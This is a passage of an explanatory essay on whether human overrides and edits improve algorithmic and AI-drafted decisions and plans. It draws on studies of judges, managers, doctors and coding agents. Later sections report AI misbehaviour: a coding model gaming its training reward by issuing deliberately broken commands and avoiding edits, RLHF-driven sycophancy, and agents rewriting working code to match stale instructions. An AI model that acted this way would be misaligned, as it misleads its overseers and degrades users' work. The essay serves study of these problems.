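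Zara tried to change the managers' focus by showing them the revenue figure that the software was maximising. This had no significant effect until the company added a reference point that helped them to interpret the figure. The share of recommendations that managers of franchised stores followed then rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4 per cent, and revenue rose too. Many of these managers had been pursuing a different goal from the one Zara had set for the software, and didn't necessarily distrust its calculations.

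### Judges and the defendants they detain

Overrides are harder to study when the decision prevents researchers from seeing what would have happened otherwise, as when a judge detains a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang worked around this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) by using differences between judges.

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges heard between 2016 and 2020 in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. By law, the judges were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence.

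A strict judge may have less misconduct among the people she releases simply because she releases fewer of them. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

Judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court's shift system assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so on average each judge saw the same mix of people. In an invented example, judges who release 80 per cent of a low-scoring group find that 10 per cent of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90 per cent find that 11 per cent do. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives an estimate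 of 12 per cent for the whole group, including people whom other judges detained. The researchers repeated this for a series of risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

The result depends heavily on this step. Without it, the researchers would have had to allow for the possibility that the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent. With the estimates, it was 90 per cent. In a more cautious version, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, the share was at least 87 per cent.

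The judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, at the release rates they had chosen. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although this figure has a wide margin of error. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 per cent misbehaved. The researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released everybody, which implies that the people judges detained were, on average, less risky than those they released.

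When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They used these weights because a judge might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, and so accept more minor misconduct to prevent serious harm. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of the same risk more equally, so a concern for racial fairness doesn't explain why the other judges did worse.

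By contrast, the results of the Dane County bail trial, described at the start, suggested that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. The two studies used different algorithms and different standards. The Dane County researchers counted unnecessary cash bail as an error, while Angelova and colleagues held the number of people released constant and compared the misconduct that followed. A judge who is right to be more lenient than an algorithm gets credit for it only under the Dane County standard.

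About 10 per cent of the judges, roughly six people, did better than the algorithm, though this estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points. But differences between judges seem to reflect skill as well as luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge's earlier results predicted her later ones, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance.

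### Hiring and lending

Employers face the same gap in the evidence, because they never see how the people they reject would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that began using a computerised test to grade applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still choose a lower-graded applicant over a higher-graded one. The researchers counted how often each manager did so and measured how long the new employees stayed, since high turnover was expensive for these companies.

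The more often managers went against the test, the sooner their employees tended to leave, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. The researchers couldn't observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, but the same company later hired some well-graded applicants whom a manager had passed over. The researchers compared how long these later hires stayed with how long the lower-graded people hired ahead of them did. The lower-graded people tended to leave sooner, whereas they should have stayed longer if the managers had spotted something the test missed. Employers care about more than how long people stay, but the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

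The evidence from lending is more favourable. In *Machine + Man* (2020), Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta gave a random group of lenders a slider that let them adjust a credit model's recommendation. These lenders departed further from the model than the others, and their lending later performed better. A lender may know that a customer has just lost its biggest contract, even though the loss won't appear in the customer's accounts for months. Lenders also find out which of their customers pay, so they have more chance to learn from their mistakes than a judge who sees a defendant once.

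These results fit those for spare parts. In both settings, people who deal regularly with a business hear news about it before that news appears in the software's data. In a short job interview, by contrast, a manager may mostly learn whether he likes the applicant.

### Finding out whose overrides to trust

An employer who wants to give more freedom to people who override well has to identify them first. How often they override isn't a reliable guide. Frequent overriding predicted worse results for the hiring managers, but Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a judge overrode the algorithm and how well she did. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode it for similar defendants. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation didn't predict skill either. The only characteristic that did was a history in law enforcement. Former police officers were 25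 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

Past results are more useful, but it takes many cases to judge one person. Each judge in the study released an average of about 500 defendants over three and a half years, and roughly 16 per cent of them misbehaved. Chance alone would make a judge's misconduct rate vary by about 1.6 percentage points either way. The average gap between the judges and the algorithm was 2.4 points, so even a record this long often can't show whether a particular judge is better or worse than the algorithm. The researchers therefore estimated the share of good judges without claiming to know exactly who they were. A company whose managers change thousands of forecasts a year could assess them much faster.

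Researchers can also test whether someone is using private information well. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the information available to the first one. The more skilled judges made better decisions than the ones it predicted for them, so they must have been making good use of information it didn't have. The less skilled judges made worse decisions than the predicted ones, and would have done better by following their own habits consistently and ignoring whatever else influenced them.

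The extra information was often in the written report that judges read before the hearing, which is usually when they made up their minds. The report included details the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and any signs of mental illness. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also put too much weight on an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

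A filter like Zalando's assesses each change separately, so the company doesn't need to rate individual managers. But nobody has shown how managers would behave once they knew about it. If the company rejected half of a manager's discounts, she might concentrate on the cases she knew most about, or stop looking for cases where the forecasts were wrong. A rule that ignored all small adjustments to sales forecasts could save time, or it could lead planners to make larger ones.

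## What happens when people edit plans and drafts written by AI?

In the most direct experiment so far, people who could edit an AI agent's plans spoiled more perfect plans than they produced by fixing flawed ones. Participants also trusted flawed plans exactly as often as perfect ones. A plan is harder to check than the forecasts and discounts in the previous section, because it has many parts and a reader may not notice that one is missing.

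### Six everyday errands

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 paid online participants six errands, such as exchanging currency or setting an alarm. For each errand, an AI agent wrote a step-by-step plan and carried it out in a simulation. One group could only watch, a second could edit the plan, a third could correct the agent's actions as it worked, and a fourth could do both. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it contained everything the agent needed. Three of the agent's plans were perfect and three were flawed.

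| Errand | Plan quality before editing | Plan quality in the two editing groups | Correct results: watching only | Editing only | Correcting actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
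| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 and 3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing lowered the quality of all three perfect plans by more than chance would explain. Of the flawed plans, only the currency plan improved, while the repair plan got worse. The 248 participants received 744 perfect plans in total, and 717 plans were perfect after editing, so participants spoiled 27 more perfect plans than they created.

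With the alarm plan, only 75 per cent of people who could edit the plan but not correct the agent's actions got the right alarms, compared with 95 per cent of those who only watched. When the researchers left out everyone who had made the plan worse, the figure for editors rose to 94 per cent, so at least about a fifth of the editors must have made it worse.

The currency plan needed only a small repair. The agent turned each main step into a single action, but the plan put two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. A tutorial had explained this rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step, but only about one editor in nine got a correct result. A few others may have fixed the plan and still got a wrong result, since the agent also made mistakes in carrying out about a third of the perfect plans.

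Editors used the delete-step button 394 times, more than the add-step and split-step buttons combined. Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed. Deleting a line that looks redundant may remove something the agent needs, such as an account number.

Correcting the agent's actions worked better for the trip to Japan. The plan was perfect, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Most people who could correct the agent still ended up with the wrong trip, but 22 or 23 per cent got the right one, compared with 3 or 6 per cent of those who couldn't. People making corrections could compare a specific itinerary with a written request, much as a translation reviser compares a sentence with the original.

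The experiment shows that editing harmed good plans, but not that giving people control made the final results worse overall. Averaged over all six errands, the groups' results didn't differ reliably.

### How far the result applies

The experiment probably understates how often people damage plans. The researchers excluded four participants who each produced more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the six original plans was that poor, so all four must have made plans worse by editing them.

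On the other hand, participants had little at stake. They earned a five-pence bonus for each high-quality plan or correct result, and the transactions were only simulated. They also had no private information, because everyone worked from the same written request.

People who use an AI agent for themselves have information it lacks. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people often didn't mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent doing something they didn't want. A change at that point can improve the result even if the plan was a sensible reading of the original request. The errands experiment couldn't detect this benefit.

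The agent was also based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now badly out of date. If newer agents write fewer flawed plans, the earlier break-even calculation implies that editing will help less, unless people become more careful about what they change.

### Steering a team of AI agents

A more recent experiment, reported in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger model and harder questions. One AI program, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, planned the work and assigned each step to another program that specialised in, say, web searches or arithmetic. The plan appeared on screen as a diagram of boxes and arrows.

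Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory each worked on eight questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. For each question, they started from a plan that could contain errors and had to produce the right answer. For half of the questions, they could edit single steps by hand or ask the planner to revise the whole plan. For the other half, they could also ask it to revise selected steps, or to merge or split steps automatically.

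Participants got 71 per cent of the answers right with the basic tools and 63 per cent with the extra tools. The difference was only four answers out of 52, which could easily be chance. The extra tools did make editing feel less demanding. Nobody ran the unedited plans for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether people's changes helped.

The plans people finished with the basic tools scored 2.9 out of 3 for including the necessary steps, but more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. A plan can list every step and still fail because a search returns the wrong figure, and someone who reviews only the plan will not see that error.

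The researchers also tested how well the planner revises a plan when told exactly what to change. They took sound plans, damaged each one in a known way and told the planner how to undo the damage. For a set of school mathematics problems, they then ran the repaired plans to check whether the answers were right.

| Repair needed | Planner rewrites the whole plan | Planner sees and rewrites only the selected steps | Planner sees everything but rewrites only the selected steps |
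|---|---|---|---|
| Reword one step | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |

Rewriting only the selected steps worked well when the rest of the plan could stay the same. It usually failed when other steps had to change too, even though the instruction was correct. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of the bicycle maker's frames and wheels. The planner did better when it could see the whole plan, but it still couldn't adjust the other steps.

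One participant compared asking for a complete rewrite to rolling dice, and worried that it would ruin the plan. In the tests, the researchers' instructions named the exact steps to change, and complete rewrites left at least 97 per cent of the other steps unchanged, on average, for every type of repair. A person who gives vaguer instructions may have more reason to worry.

### Programmers and coding agents

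Programmers often edit an AI agent's plan before it writes any code. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they said they preferred to settle the design early because changing code later takes more work. Some told the agent which of several methods to use, or explained their company's coding practices. These programmers had the private information that participants in the errands experiment lacked.

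There is little data on whether people's edits improve AI-written plans, partly because programmers seldom publish the plans. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found few plan files in public code repositories, though programmers probably keep more on their own computers.

There are better records of what people do with the code itself. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to make their work with coding agents public. About 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote ended up in a saved version of the project. People discarded 30 per cent, agents replaced 8 per cent themselves, and people overwrote the remaining 3 per cent or so with their own code. People therefore discarded roughly ten times as much as they rewrote.

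In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users also responded to about 46 per cent of the agent's turns by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They therefore exercised control mostly by rejecting work or asking for another draft, and revised little of it themselves.

Code that people helped to write had fewer apparent security flaws than code written almost entirely by AI agents. An automatic checker found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines when agents had written more than 99 per cent of the code, 0.15 when people and agents had both contributed, and 0.12 when people had written all of it. People's changes may have made the code safer, but programmers chose how much to leave to the agent, and may have left it more of the work on quick experiments where security mattered less. The sample also includes only people willing to publish their sessions.

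### When the agent can undo a bad edit

In the errands experiment, the agent carried out whatever plan it received, so a harmful edit usually led to a wrong result. A coding agent can test its work and correct a person's mistake. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed in doing this.

Researchers gave nine AI models 200 programming problems. While a model worked, the researchers' software changed a few lines of the code the model was looking at and sent it a message saying the user had made the change. Another AI had written these changes to look plausible but prevent a correct solution. The software could make the same change up to three times.

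| Model | Problems solved alone | Problems solved despite the bad edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| Average of all nine | 74.2% | 66.5% |

The two strongest models lost less than two percentage points, while the weakest lost more than 16. Skill at solving problems alone didn't guarantee a small loss. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place without the edits to eighth with them. In 63 per cent of the failed attempts, the agent had kept the user's faulty code.

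These results suggest that a harmful revision matters less if a capable agent can still change the plan afterwards. They don't measure how often people make harmful revisions. The user was wrong every time, so an agent could do well by ignoring any change it disagreed with. That would be a mistake if, for example, a programmer corrected the code to follow an unwritten safety rule, because the agent should keep her correction even if the code passes its tests without it. A fair test of the agent's judgment would include both good and bad edits.

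Agents can also follow bad advice too closely. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), researchers gave a web-browsing agent written guidance for 165 tasks. The guidance turned 20 failures into successes but also turned 14 successes into failures, a net gain of six tasks. The agent needed far fewer actions on the 20 tasks it newly completed, but on others, incomplete or misleading guidance sent it to the wrong page.

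### Deciding and creating

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), the largest review of people working with AI, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments covering many kinds of task. They compared people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. On a test where scores typically differ from the average by about 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points.

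Within that average, combining people and AI brought a gain of 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI on their own, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. In nearly all of these experiments, the person made the final decision. People would produce this pattern if they gave their own opinion too much weight, as they did in the experiments on advice.

Combinations also did worse on tasks where people chose between options, with a loss of 0.27. On tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did better, with a gain of 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks could still be due to chance. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

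A manager editing a plan makes decisions, such as whether it is good enough to approve, and also creates something, such as a better third step. The review can't show which part of her work helps. It also covers experiments published up to mid-2023, most of which tested systems much less capable than today's.

Expecting a combination to beat both the person and the AI working alone is also a high standard. Combinations usually did better than people alone, and an employer may not know in advance whether the person or the AI would do better. But when the AI's drafts are clearly better than the person's own, the review gives little reason to expect the person's changes to improve them.

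A person and an AI can also do well together without any useful editing by the person. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals. Those with access to ChatGPT finished about 40 per cent faster and got higher marks. About two-thirds of those who used it said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and the people who spent longer editing didn't get noticeably better marks, so most of the improvement seems to have come from ChatGPT's draft.

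### Translations, messages to patients and battle plans

Translators have edited machine translations for decades, a practice called post-editing. Common guidelines tell them to keep as much of the machine's wording as they can, since clients mainly want to save time. In *Post-editing Quality* (2017), Maarit Koponen and Leena Salmi checked whether each change that translation students made was correct and whether it was necessary. Most changes were correct, but a substantial share were unnecessary.

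Some unnecessary changes are harmless, such as replacing "begin" with "start", which takes a few seconds and doesn't change the meaning. But an editor can introduce an error each time she rewords something, and the better the draft, the larger the share of her changes that will be a matter of taste.

Better drafts can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Masaru Yamada found in *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by Student Translators* (2019) that newer translation software produced more fluent text than an older kind, but students corrected a smaller share of its errors. The errors looked more like those a person would make. A fluent mistranslation lacks the clumsy phrasing that would prompt an editor to check the original.

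Doctors face a similar problem when AI drafts messages to their patients. In *The Effect of Using a Large Language Model to Respond to Patient Messages* (2024), Shan Chen and colleagues asked six cancer specialists to answer invented patient questions, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. In about 7 per cent of their assessments, the doctors thought a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, often because it understated how urgently the patient needed care.

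The edited replies resembled the AI's drafts more than the replies that doctors had written themselves. The doctors may have adopted good advice they would otherwise have left out, or the draft may have kept them from thinking of something better. To find out which, independent doctors would have to score each draft and its edited version without knowing which was which.

Military planners can test both the original and revised plans in a simulation. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich, researchers for the US Army, did this in *COA-GPT* (2024). A language model drafted plans for a battle in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, then revised them in response to a person's comments. The revised plans generally scored better.

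This is encouraging, but it concerns only one scenario, which the developers knew well. The person also sent the plan back with instructions, so the model could adjust the rest. A commander who rewrote one part herself might have got a worse result, as Haig seems to have done on the Somme. A plan that beats a computer opponent also might not beat a person who could work out the attacker's intentions.

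### Approving work that looks right

So far, most of the harm has come from people changing something that was right, but people also approve work that is wrong, often because it looks finished. In the errands experiment, the participants who couldn't edit had to say whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. They trusted flawed plans as often as perfect ones, at an average of 87 per cent. The share who trusted a plan ranged from 79 to 97 per cent for the flawed plans and from 81 to 97 per cent for the perfect ones.

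People who could edit the plans were less confident about them but no better at judging them. One participant reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Programmers can make the same mistake even when they check the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran general checks that couldn't expose the defect, and some found evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

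Suppose an AI agent writes a program that adds up a shop's monthly sales but leaves out the last day of each month. The program runs without crashing, and its totals look plausible. To find the fault, the programmer has to add up one month separately or test the program on a made-up month with sales only on the last day. Nothing on the screen suggests either check, so she has to think of one herself.

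Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't ensure that they catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read a detailed log of its steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. An employer who judged the display by speed and user satisfaction would think it had improved the checking.

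In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 doctors to review AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a planted error. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the flawed drafts unedited.

Checking also takes effort that people may not keep up. In the study of multi-agent plans, sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, and participants examined intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted answers that merely looked plausible. A working day of reviewing AI drafts is much longer, and if most of the drafts are good, careful checking will rarely turn up a problem.

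If a manager tells her staff to question the AI more, they might catch more errors but also change more sound drafts. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants tasks that suited GPT-4 and one designed to mislead it. On the tasks that suited it, consultants who kept more of its text tended to get higher marks. On the misleading one, consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The consultants needed to know which kind of task they had, and they couldn't have learned that from a general rule to trust the AI more or less.

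How often people edit AI drafts and plans doesn't show whether they are changing sound work or approving flawed work. When agents wrote almost all of the code, programmers kept 65 per cent of what the agents produced, compared with 56 per cent when programmers and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agents may have written better code in those sessions, or people may have examined it less closely. Similarly, if 20 of 100 plans are flawed, a reviewer who changes 20 may have repaired every flawed one, or rewritten 20 sound ones and approved all the flawed ones.

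## Which findings about human subordinates carry over to AI systems?

The arithmetic of revision is the same for AI agents. The loss of effort doesn't carry over in its human form, because an AI agent doesn't get discouraged when someone rewrites its plan. But companies train AI systems on people's reactions to the systems' work, which can produce similar problems.

### Errors and information

The earlier weighting formula and break-even calculation depend only on the planner's and reviewer's errors, so they apply equally whether a person or a program wrote the draft. The reviewer is still a person, so she may still give her own opinion too much weight.

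Delegating to an AI agent often changes who has the private information. In most models of delegation, the subordinate knows local facts that his superior doesn't. With an AI agent, the superior may know things the agent doesn't, like the users who hadn't mentioned which toothpaste they wanted.

A manager who knows things the agent doesn't can still lose effective control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can acquire real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, by choosing which options managers see, even if they approve every decision. If an AI agent reduces 40 suppliers to a shortlist of three, a manager can reorder the list, but she may never learn that the agent left out the best one.

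### Effort and volume

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate makes less effort when he expects to be overruled, but an AI agent that has no information about the review will write the same plan whether or not someone will change it.

Training can bring the problem back. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, with rewards based on users' responses. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Composer learned to ask users questions instead of making risky changes to code, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, it would have edited less and less. It had also learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands instead of penalising them.

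A nervous employee, like Composer, might ask for guidance to put off a risky decision. But Cursor could fix the problem by changing Composer's reward, which is much easier than changing an employee's motives. The company reports that this kind of training made Composer's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code, though that doesn't show the edits were correct.

AI agents also produce far more drafts. Overloading a superior can make human subordinates work harder, as described earlier, but overloading her with an AI agent's drafts only makes her check less. A manager with six hours to review plans can spend half an hour on each of 12 from her staff, but only three minutes on each of 120 from an AI agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, want designers to establish how many agents an expert can oversee reliably without becoming too tired.

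A superior also learns less from skimming an AI agent's plan than from skimming an employee's. If an employee's plan is full of typing errors, he may have been careless about its substance too, but an AI agent's plan usually reads smoothly whether or not it is sound.

### Learning the reviewer's mistakes

When people edit an AI system's drafts, a company can use the edits to train the next version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this. The simplest is to train the model to imitate the edited text. Another is to use each edit only as evidence that the user preferred the edited text to the original.

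A second language model played the user, with hidden preferences such as bullet points or a formal greeting. This user corrected each draft for every preference in one set of training data, and for only some of them each time in the other. The researchers then measured how much editing the trained model's drafts needed from a thorough user, relative to their length.

| Training method | Summaries: trained on thorough edits | Summaries: trained on partial edits | Emails: trained on thorough edits | Emails: trained on partial edits |
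|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Learn which version the user preferred | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Training a system to imitate thorough edits nearly halved the editing its summaries needed, but imitating partial edits barely helped. A manager who only fixes the first paragraph may teach the system to leave the others as they are. Learning from preferences worked better with partial edits but made the summaries worse when the edits were thorough. Combining the two methods usually did better than imitation alone.

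The theory assumes that users tend to improve drafts. For example, if the ideal system is four times as likely to produce version B as version A, users must change A into B four times as often as B into A. Under this assumption, repeated editing moves drafts towards the ideal.

An AI system trained on its reviewer's revisions can compound her mistakes. Suppose a manager cuts every cost estimate by 10 per cent, and her company trains each new version of the system to imitate the revised figures. The system correctly estimates a cost of 100, and she changes it to 90. The next version estimates 90, and she changes it to 81. After one more round, the figure is about 73. A human subordinate who expected the cuts would probably have padded his estimates instead.

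Misra and colleagues judged each method by how little the user changed afterwards. A system does well on that measure if it makes the same mistakes the reviewer would have made. If people delete plan steps that look redundant, as many did in the errands experiment, a system trained on their edits could learn to leave out needed details such as the account number.

### Learning to agree

A language model can also learn to please users by endorsing what they believe at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. It may learn this from a common kind of training in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly.

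*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a mild preference for agreement can grow during this process. An idealised version of the training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false claim 20 per cent of the time, and answers that agree score one point more than answers that correct the user. The model will agree 40 per cent of the time with *β* = 1, and 65 per cent with *β* = 2. A model that is more confident in the correct answer, and initially agrees only 1 per cent of the time, will agree only 7 per cent of the time with *β* = 2.

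To see how often scores favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions on which the user had hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average than correcting ones for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

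Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because she may share the mistake in it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, training on edits is especially prone to the bias, since the manager who gives the instructions usually also edits the draft.

Sycophancy also extends beyond factual questions to moral ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models, in 48 per cent of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. A manager who asks such a system whether her change improves the plan may learn very little if it says yes.

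### Objecting and obeying anyway

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank can keep junior crew from raising concerns. They warn that sycophancy could make AI agents similarly reluctant to challenge a request.

Recent coding agents can notice a problem, report it and still comply. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects, each with an instruction file that contradicted the existing code. For example, the file might say to report progress with one command when all the code used another. They ran two agents twice on each project, asking them to add a feature. They then repeated the test with a sentence added to the user's general instructions, telling the agents to follow the existing code when the two conflicted and to report the conflict.

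| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs in which the agent mentioned the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs in which the agent rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Choices that followed the code once the sentence was added | 94.4% | 88.3% |

When Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, the project's original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. With the extra sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, and both reported conflicts in every run.

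Claude Code behaved rather like Rawlinson, who argued against Haig's objectives and then ordered the attack. But Xu and Wu attribute its behavior to training rather than to rank or gratitude. The agent receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them.

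A manager can't expect to make her staff more independent by adding one sentence to their instructions. However, the code was always right in this experiment, and the same sentence would do harm in a project with outdated code. The agents also faced a conflict between two written sources rather than a person's change to their plan. The strongest agents in Tan and colleagues' experiment usually still solved the problem after receiving a bad edit from a supposed user.

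Agents may also agree to a correction and then fail to apply it. In *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents satisfied 31.6 per cent of users' relevant preferences without rules from earlier corrections, and 70.1 per cent when the corrections were turned into rules that software checked as the agents worked. An employee who ignored corrections this often might resent the manager, but an agent may have lost track of them.

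### When disobedience would help

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is about whether an AI system should carry out a change that it calculates is a mistake. In the paper's model, the system's only goal is to give its user what she wants, but it doesn't know what that is. The user knows how much she cares about each feature of the options, such as price or speed. Each time, she orders one option, usually the best one, and she makes mistakes less often when they would be worse for her.

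An obedient AI system always follows its superior's latest order. Another system might instead estimate her preferences from all her orders so far and choose the action that best suits them. Milli and colleagues prove that a system that does this perfectly never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that obeying every order is best only if the superior never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the system can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

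The proof assumes that the system's model includes everything the user cares about. Suppose a traveller chooses the better of two flights 80 per cent of the time. A booking assistant that obeys her is also right 80 per cent of the time, while one that has learned exactly how she weighs price against departure time is always right. Now suppose she also needs step-free boarding, which the assistant's model leaves out. If this need decides 30 per cent of her bookings and the assistant can only guess on those, it is right 85 per cent of the time. If the need decides half of her bookings, the assistant is right 75 per cent of the time, which is worse than obeying.

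Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. Systems whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than systems that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made systems obey more than necessary, but they still outperformed those that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what users care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

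A system can also look for signs that its model is incomplete. Suppose three flights cost £100, £120 and £140 and leave at eight, ten and twelve o'clock. If the system scores each flight by a weighted sum of price and departure time, the first or last will always score at least as well as the middle one. A traveller who keeps choosing the middle flight probably cares about something else. Milli and colleagues suggest that a system obey orders for a trial period, and continue to obey if its model can't explain them.

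### When it pays to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch the system off. The person can only veto the action. The system's objective is the same as hers, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her.

If the human supervisor always judges correctly, the system can't lose by asking her, because she will stop the action only when it would hurt her. If she makes mistakes, whether the system should ask depends on how sure it is that the action is good. Suppose a good action is worth 10 to her, a bad one is worth −20, and switching the system off is worth 0.

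| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |

A system that is 80 per cent sure should ask even someone who is wrong a quarter of the time, but a system that is justifiably 98 per cent sure should ask only someone who is almost never wrong.

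Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a system whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of asking over the system's best alternative is

*σ*²*s* − |*μ*|*c*

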